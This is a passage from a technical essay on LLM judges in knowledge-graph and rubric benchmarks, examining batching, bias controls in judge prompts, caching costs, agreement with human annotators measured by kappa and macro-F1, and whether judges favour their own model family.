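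*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found practically no difference between judging each criterion in a separate call and judging the whole rubric at once on RiceChem, a collection of graded chemistry answers. Judging the whole rubric at once lowered one model's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised another's by 0.7. But each answer had only about seven criteria, and individual verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to bring judges' assessments closer to people's. On balance, separate calls seem at least as accurate, and the advantage is probably larger for weaker judges.

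A judge given a long list may also skip an item or merge two. In DRBench Pro's prompt, Huang and colleagues require exactly one result for each rubric, under its original identifier. A program can then find missing results and ask for them again. Otherwise, a skipped triple might count as not covered. Xie and Alanwar mention only a few items without a valid verdict in batches of 25, so missing verdicts are probably a smaller problem than changed ones.

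### FinReflectKG-EvalBench and its bias controls

Some benchmarks give the judge instructions meant to limit its biases. *FinReflectKG* (Dimino, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, FinReflectKG-EvalBench, which grades triples that language models extract from the annual reports of large American companies. The judge, Qwen3-32B, decides whether each triple is faithful to the text, precise and relevant. It also rates how completely the triples cover each passage.

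The prompt has four bias controls:

- When uncertain, the judge must answer no.
- It may not use knowledge from outside the text.
- The position of a sentence in the text must not affect the verdict.
- The length of a triple must not affect it either.

The judge also gets worked examples for each criterion. It writes its verdict first and then a reason of up to 15 words, a rule called commit-then-justify. A language model writes from left to right, so a persuasive but wrong reason can't change a verdict that comes before it. But the judge also can't work through a difficult case in writing before giving its verdict, which could make it less accurate when a reference triple follows only from a chain of predicted ones.

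Zhang and colleagues offer some support for the rule. They compared verdicts given before a written critique, after one, and without one, and putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more likely to accept a criterion, so a benchmark that adopts the rule may need the instruction to answer no when uncertain.

These controls do little about batching. The position control applies to sentences in the source text, not to the order of the triples being judged. The output is a list of verdicts, so the prompt can apparently handle several triples at once. If it does, the judge still writes each verdict after the first following its verdicts and reasons for earlier triples. Dimino and colleagues also set the judge's temperature to zero, so it always chooses the most likely token. But Xie and Alanwar's models did this too, and their verdicts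 still changed with the batch.

Dimino and colleagues call judges with such controls a reliable alternative to human annotation, but they don't report a comparison with human verdicts. The controls are sensible, though their effect is unknown because the paper doesn't report results without them.

### What the benchmarks disclose

*VibeSearchBench* reports splitting the reference triples into batches and judging them in parallel, but it doesn't specify the batch size, whether related triples stay together, or whether the order is random. It also omits the judge prompt, so nobody could repeat the grading exactly from the paper alone.

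Huang and colleagues print the full prompt for DRBench Pro, which contains the research question, the complete report and "several rubric objects", but they don't give the number of rubrics per call in the prompt or the cost breakdown. Judging cost $0.27 per report on average, or $629 for all 2,304 reports, which is less than a tenth of a cent per rubric. The judge writes a reason of up to 50 words for each rubric, so larger batches don't reduce the cost of this output. For a report with 306 rubrics, the reasons could total 15,300 words.

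The prompt's output format puts the score before the reason, as in FinReflectKG-EvalBench. The order probably matters less here, because Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reasons before it writes its answer.

DRBench Pro's prompt is also well suited to a cheaper form of single judgments. Many providers store the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next call starts with the same text. Xie and Alanwar give the cost per item, measured in full-price input tokens:

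```
one item per call, with stored text   = c × S + L
batches of k items, nothing stored    = S / k + L

S = length of the shared text     L = length of one item
c = price of stored text as a share of the normal price
```

In the earlier example, S is the predicted graph with 8,000 tokens and L is 20. Anthropic and, for its newer models, OpenAI charge at most a tenth of the normal price for stored text, so c = 0.1. A single judgment then costs as much as 820 tokens at the normal price, and all 298 cost about 244,000 instead of 2.4 million. That is still about three times as much as ordinary batches of 30, and using stored text in the batches too would reduce their cost to 14,000. The formula leaves out the judge's answers and the one-time charge for storing the text. It also applies only if the shared text comes first, as the report does in DRBench Pro.

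### A simple test

A benchmark's makers can measure the effect of batching without any new human labels. They could take 20 tasks and two agents with similar scores, which gives about 12,000 verdicts on reference triples, and grade them in four ways:

1. in the original batches
2. in the original batches again, to measure how much the judge varies by itself
3. in new batches with the triples in random order
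4. one triple at a time

With stored text and the assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading the material for the single judgments would cost about $10. The makers could report how many verdicts changed, how much precision, recall and F1 changed, and whether the two agents swapped ranks. Precision needs its own check because none of the experiments above asked a judge to list its evidence from a graph. If the third grading differed from the first no more than the second did, the choice of batches would hardly matter. A clear difference in the fourth grading would mean that batching itself shifts the scores, and people could check a sample of the changed verdicts to see which method is right more often.

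## How far LLM judges agree with people and with one another

A judge can give a triple the same verdict in every batch and be wrong every time, so benchmark makers compare their judges with people. Most published figures show how often individual verdicts are right. A leaderboard also depends on whether the judge ranks systems as people would and whether its mistakes help some systems more than others. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

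### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for agreement by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their total number of "covered" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

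Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for "covered" and "not covered", with the human verdicts taken as correct. A judge therefore can't score well by getting only the more common verdict right.

Here are three imaginary judges, each compared with people on 100 triples:

| Judge | Covered, according to people | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not covered" | 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
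| Right about 90% of each kind | 10 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Right about 90% of each kind | 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The judge in the middle row marks 18 triples as covered, 9 of them wrongly. Chance agreement is 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.756, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.59.

All three judges have the same percent agreement, even though the first is useless. The judges in the last two rows are equally good, but their kappas differ because the samples differ. A kappa from a sample with few covered triples therefore isn't directly comparable with one from a balanced sample.

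### VibeSearchBench: three judges and the experts

*VibeSearchBench* had domain experts review 50 randomly chosen agent runs, then compared three LLM judges with the experts on whether reference triples were covered. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the recall each judge would report for an agent with a true recall of 30%.

| Judge | Agreement overall | On covered triples | On uncovered triples | True recall of 30% measured as |
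|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 98.92% | 98.64% | 99.20% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.76% | 99.36% | 98.16% | 31.1% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 98.56% | 98.00% | 99.12% | 30.0% |

VibeSearchBench doesn't give the number of triples behind these percentages, but the most likely sample is 1,250 covered and 1,250 uncovered triples, or 25 of each from every run. Each overall figure is exactly the mean of the covered and uncovered figures beside it, as it would be if the sample had equal numbers of each. The six covered and uncovered figures are also all multiples of 0.08%, which is 1 in 1,250.

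If that is right, Kimi made 27 mistakes in 2,500 verdicts, Qwen 31 and Seed 36. Gaps this small could easily be due to chance, so the check doesn't show which judge is best. Kappa would be between 0.97 and 0.98 for all three. If the judges also graded the same triples, Qwen and Seed, which made the most mistakes, disagreed on at most 31 + 36 = 67 of them, so any two judges agreed at least 97.3% of the time.

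Seed made the most mistakes but would measure recall most accurately in this example. It would miss 2% of the covered triples, which lowers measured recall by 0.6 points, and wrongly accept 0.88% of the uncovered ones, which raises it by the same amount. Qwen is more lenient, and its mistakes mostly raise measured recall. These figures assume that the experts' verdicts decided which triples counted as covered. If the makers instead sorted the triples by each judge's own verdict, Qwen would understate recall, and a measured 30% would mean a true recall of 31.1%. In both cases the error is about a point at most, much less than an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task.

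These figures are very high and may be inflated. VibeSearchBench doesn't report how often two experts agreed with each other, or whether the experts could see a judge's verdict when they gave their own. People who review a verdict tend to accept it unless it is clearly wrong. If the experts had started from one judge's verdicts, they should have agreed with that judge more often than with the other two, but no judge came out ahead. The experts may instead have reviewed each judge's verdicts separately, which would have raised agreement for all three.

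A random sample also contains mostly easy triples. If the hard ones, such as the third-party licence for CryEngine, are rare enough, a judge could get most of them wrong and still agree with experts on 98% of the sample. Reporting agreement separately for direct matches and derived triples would show whether this happens.

The check also doesn't test precision, which depends on how thoroughly the judge lists the supporting triples. A judge could omit some of these triples throughout the benchmark and still get every coverage verdict right. If the judge listed only nine in ten, Claude Opus 4.6's precision in OpenClaw, published as 26.9%, would really be about 29.9%, and its F1 would be about two points higher.

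### DRBench Pro: verdicts on rubrics

In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 3,695 rubric verdicts from 12 reports, each from a different subject area. They calculated macro-F1 for each report and averaged the results. The left column counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", as the benchmark does when scoring, and the right column keeps all three grades.

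| Judge | Macro-F1, two grades | Macro-F1, three grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

All three judges agree with people less when partial credit is a separate grade. DeepSeek's agreement drops the most, moving it from second place to third. It seems to identify fully satisfied rubrics about as well as the others but to apply "partially" differently. This supports the decision to give credit only for fully satisfied rubrics, although a report then gets no credit for a half-right fact.

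Macro-F1 does not directly show how many mistakes a judge makes. Suppose a report has 308 rubrics, the average in this sample, and people mark 60 of them as satisfied. A judge that misses 10 of the 60 and wrongly accepts 10 others has a macro-F1 of about 0.90, agrees with people on 94% of the rubrics, and has a kappa of about 0.79. If Gemini's mistakes follow roughly this pattern, it is wrong several times as often as the judges in VibeSearchBench. A higher error rate is plausible because a rubric often combines several details, and the judge has to find them in a long report instead of a list of triples.

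Mistakes on first-hop rubrics affect the score most because of the weight these rubrics carry. But the human check included only about 120 of them, or 3% of the sample, so the published macro-F1 mostly reflects third-hop verdicts. Gemini may well be better at first-hop rubrics, since they concern the main subjects of a report, but we can't tell from the overall figure.

The paper's main text describes the labels as "human-reviewed", which could mean that people graded each rubric from scratch or that they corrected a model's verdicts. Correcting existing verdicts would favor the model that supplied them, and this could explain part of Gemini's lead over the other two judges.

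### High agreement when nearly everything is valid

A study of climate science shows that a high percentage can mean little. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract triples from research papers, along with the passage meant to support each one. One triple states that severe floods affected central and western Africa, and its passage describes the floods of 2012. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three annotators with PhDs in related fields then judged whether the passage supported the triple for 1,000 triples.

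| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 94.6% | 0.616 |
| Annotators 1 and 3 | 95.6% | 0.667 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | 96.0% | 0.689 |
| Gemini and each annotator | 95.0% to 96.2% | 0.640 to 0.700 |
| Gemini and the majority of annotators | 97.7% | 0.798 |

Gemini's agreement with the majority is almost as high as the figures from VibeSearchBench, but its kappa is much lower. The published agreement and kappa imply that people accepted about 94% of the triples. A judge that accepted every triple would therefore also agree with them on about 94%, with a kappa of 0.

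How the judge handles the 60 or so invalid triples matters most in this sample. Gemini and the majority disagreed on 23 of the 1,000 triples. If half of those were invalid triples that Gemini accepted, it let through about 12, or one in five of the invalid ones. At the same error rates, Gemini would agree with people only about 90% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of valid and invalid triples.

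Gemini compares better with single annotators, and on this task it was about as reliable as one trained person. When three people choose between two verdicts, every split decision leaves exactly one of them in the minority. The pairwise figures imply that annotators 1, 2 and 3 were in the minority on about 29, 25 and 15 triples respectively. Gemini disagreed with the majority on 23, which is within that range even though each annotator had the advantage of helping to form the majority.

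The annotators had an easier task than the experts in VibeSearchBench, because they saw one triple and one passage instead of a graph with hundreds of triples. They still disagreed with one another 4% to 5% of the time, which is the main reason to question the almost 99% agreement between experts and judges in VibeSearchBench. Perhaps matching a triple to a list requires less interpretation than deciding whether a passage supports it. But the figure would be far more convincing if a second expert graded the same triples without seeing any other verdicts.

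### The same model with two prompts

The climate study uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both as a validator, to decide which triples enter the final graph, and as an evaluator, to measure how many triples are correct. In both roles, the model judges whether a passage supports a triple and may use its own knowledge to fill in missing names. The validator's prompt also gives the type of each entity. On the same 39,964 triples, the validator accepted 81% and the evaluator 94%.

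By majority vote, the annotators accepted 79% of the triples in the human sample that the validator had rejected. In one case, the passage says that the land surface model "is upgraded" to a version called CLM4.0 but doesn't name the climate model it belongs to. The validator rejected a triple that named the climate model, while the annotators accepted it.

The 97.7% agreement probably comes from the evaluator's prompt, although Acharya and colleagues describe the agreement study as a test of the validator's task. It can't come from the validator as it ran in the pipeline. At its usual rejection rate, the validator would have disagreed with the majority on at least 90 of the 1,000 triples, but the study found only 23 disagreements.

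An agreement figure therefore applies to a model together with its prompt. A 13-point difference in acceptance between two similar prompts is larger than most of the gaps between agents on VibeSearchBench. The VibeSearchBench paper doesn't include its judge prompt, which matters because anyone who writes a new prompt for Kimi K2.6 can't assume the judge will still agree with experts 98.92% of the time.

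### GRID checks precision separately

Unlike VibeSearchBench, *GRID* tested its judge on precision as well as recall. Its reference graphs describe cyberattacks reported in security articles. For each edge, the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, returns the edge's number, a yes or no, and its evidence, which can be a passage from the article or the matching edges in the other graph.

For precision, the judge accepts a predicted edge if the article supports it or it means the same as a reference edge. For recall, it accepts a reference edge if the predicted graph contains an equivalent edge or a combination of edges that expresses it. A chain of edges counts only if the article supports every step and the subject stays the same. These rules are more lenient about detail than VibeSearchBench's, because either edge can be more general than the other as long as both refer to the same fact.

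The researchers improved the prompt on trial outputs and then froze it before the human review. Three reviewers saw the judge's verdicts on 378 edges and recorded whether they agreed. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Both accept | Only the judge accepts | Only people accept | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (187 edges) | 33 | 9 | 7 | 138 | 91.4% | 0.75 |
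| Precision (191 edges) | 92 | 13 | 24 | 62 | 80.6% | 0.60 |

Raw agreement was higher for recall than for precision partly because of the mix of edges. The predicted graphs missed most of the reference edges in the sample, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with people on 79% of the recall verdicts. But kappa, calculated from the counts, is also lower for precision, so the judge was worse at judging precision.

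The direction of the mistakes matters even more, because opposite mistakes offset each other. On recall, the judge's nine wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections nearly cancel out, so recall for this sample is 22.5% by the judge's labels and 21.4% by people's. On precision, the judge wrongly rejected almost twice as many edges as it wrongly accepted, so precision is 55.0% by its labels and 60.7% by people's. Validating the judge on recall alone would have missed this gap of nearly 6 points.

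The 6 points don't apply to VibeSearchBench, whose precision measures relevance instead of truth. They do show that a judge can be nearly unbiased on one component of F1 (precision or recall) and clearly biased on the other.

Some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers. On articles from GRID's own collection, one reviewer agreed with every precision verdict and another with 62.5%. On articles from the CTINexus collection, the two reviewers' figures were reversed. Percentages such as 62.5%, which is five out of eight, suggest that each reviewer saw only a handful of edges from some collections. GRID doesn't report how often two reviewers agreed on the same edge, so we can't tell the judge's mistakes from differences between reviewers.

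### Does the judge rank systems as people would?

A judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly, as long as it makes them equally often for every system. The relation for recall is simple:

```
measured recall = a + (c − a) × true recall

c = share of covered triples that the judge accepts
a = share of uncovered triples that the judge accepts
```

If a and c are the same for every agent, a higher true recall always gives a higher measured recall, but the gaps between agents shrink. In GRID's sample, c is 33/40, or 82.5%, and a is 9/147, or 6.1%. At those rates, two systems whose true recall differs by 10 points would differ by 7.6 points in measured recall. With enough triples to average out chance, the judge would rank them correctly.

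Small differences in a or c between agents can distort comparisons more. In OpenClaw, Seed2.0 Pro has a recall of 24.8% and GPT-5.4 has 24.3%. If the judge wrongly accepted one more in every hundred of Seed's uncovered triples than of GPT-5.4's, Seed's recall would be about 0.75 points too high, more than the 0.5-point gap between them. The experts' check is too small to detect such a difference. It covers fifty runs across seven models, or about seven runs per model, and each judge made 27 to 36 mistakes in total, an average of only four or five per model.

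DRBench Pro tests ranking more directly. Six agents each wrote a report on each of 12 cases, and three experts rated the 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality. For each case, Huang and colleagues compared the benchmark's ranking of the six reports with the ranking from the experts' average ratings, using Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations. Both are 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation.

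| Experts' rating | Score compared with it | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | DRBench Pro's overall coverage | 0.833 | 0.751 |
| Overall quality | Average of the coverage at each hop | 0.718 | 0.615 |
| Overall quality | Plain share of rubrics satisfied | 0.597 | 0.508 |
| Breadth | DRBench Pro's breadth | 0.777 | 0.696 |
| Depth | DRBench Pro's depth | 0.813 | 0.727 |

Six reports form 15 pairs, so a Kendall correlation of 0.751 means that the benchmark and the experts rank about 13 of the pairs in the same order. A plain count matches the experts' order in about 11.

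The first three rows use the same verdicts from Gemini. Only the weighting differs, and changing it raises the correlation by more than 0.2. Giving each hop equal weight achieves about half of that improvement. Accurate verdicts are therefore not enough for a good ranking if the formula that combines them doesn't reflect what people care about. The experts evidently cared more about a subject's main directions than its remote details, as the formula's designers had assumed.

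Removing parts of the formula also lowers the correlation with the experts. When an agent misses the fact that connects deeper facts to the root, DRBench Pro takes away a quarter of the credit for those deeper facts, and Spearman's correlation for depth is 0.813. The correlation falls to 0.755 if the agent gets no credit for them and to 0.761 if it gets full credit. With only 12 cases, differences of this size are uncertain.

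This test covers the order of reports within a case. The six agents all score between 44.8 and 47.8 overall on the full benchmark, so the experts were mostly judging which agent happened to write the better report for a given case. That is harder than telling a strong agent from a weak one, which makes the correlations more impressive. But they don't show whether experts would agree with the leaderboard's order of agents, for example that GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly better overall than Perplexity Sonar Deep Research. The average expert rating for each agent would help to answer that.

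### Do judges favour their own models?

All three judges that the experts checked in VibeSearchBench are also among the models being tested. Seed2.0 Pro also plays the user in every conversation. In DRBench Pro, the judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models being tested include Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the other two candidates for judge, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rebuild with Kimi addressed a different problem, which was that Claude had built the test.

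A judge has less room for favouritism when it checks an answer against a reference than when it rates the answer's overall quality. If the reference dates a report to 1713 and the agent wrote 1736, the years don't match, whatever style the judge prefers. Borderline cases leave more room for favouritism. For example, a judge may more easily recognise what an agent's relation name means if the judge would have chosen the same name. Similarly, in a rubric-based benchmark, a judge might more readily find a fact in prose that resembles its own.

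Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that in translation, Claude's advantage on its own test grew when it also graded the answers. Judging a translation involves more taste than matching a fact to a list, so the effect is probably smaller on a graph benchmark.

A judge can still favor its own runs even if its overall agreement with experts is high. Suppose the 50 runs in VibeSearchBench were spread evenly over the seven models, with 1,250 uncovered triples in total. About 180 of these would come from Kimi's own runs. As a judge, Kimi wrongly accepted ten uncovered triples. If all ten came from its own runs, it would have wrongly accepted 5.6% of its own uncovered triples and none from the other models' runs. That would add about 4 points to its recall, enough to lift it from sixth place to third in OpenClaw, and its agreement with the experts would still be 98.92%. This is an extreme case and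 there is no sign that it happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

The rankings suggest that any favouritism is too weak to determine which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lead VibeSearchBench, and neither is among the three judges. In DRBench Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks seventh. A small bias could still affect the middle of the table. If Gemini's DRBench Pro score were 0.8 points too high, correcting it would move Gemini down to tenth.

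A judge can also favour a system, regardless of model family, because it has already filtered that system's output. Acharya and colleagues compared their own pipeline with KARMA, another system that extracts triples from scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.1% of their pipeline's triples correct and 92.3% of KARMA's. But the same model had already served as the pipeline's validator and removed the triples it rated doubtful, so it was likely to judge the remaining ones correct.

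Human annotators confirmed the higher figure, accepting 625 (99.0%) of the 631 triples in their sample that had passed every filter. The study doesn't report a similar check of KARMA's triples, but validating a comparison requires people to check verdicts on both systems. If Gemini was too strict with KARMA's wording, the true gap is smaller than 7 points.

Benchmark makers could look for favouritism without collecting new human labels. In VibeSearchBench, all three judges could grade the runs of all seven agents. A lenient judge would score every agent higher than the other judges do, while a judge that favours itself would raise its own score more than the rest. If Kimi gave every other agent the same recall as Qwen and Seed did, but gave itself 27% where they gave it 25%, the two-point gap would suggest favouritism. The makers could then exclude each judge when averaging the scores of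 models from its own family.

DRBench Pro already has most of the data for such a check. Experts rated 72 reports, 12 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so Huang and colleagues could test whether the Gemini judge places those 12 higher than the experts do, relative to the other five agents' reports. With so few reports, they could detect only a large bias, which is the kind that would matter most.

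Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that their verdicts are right than agreement with people. Models are trained on much of the same text and may misapply a rule in the same way. For instance, they may all accept a chain with a missing link because the missing fact was in their training data. People should therefore check some of the triples on which all the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ. The judges differ on few triples. If the three judges in VibeSearchBench graded the same 2,500 triples, they disagreed on at most 94, which an expert could review in a day or two.
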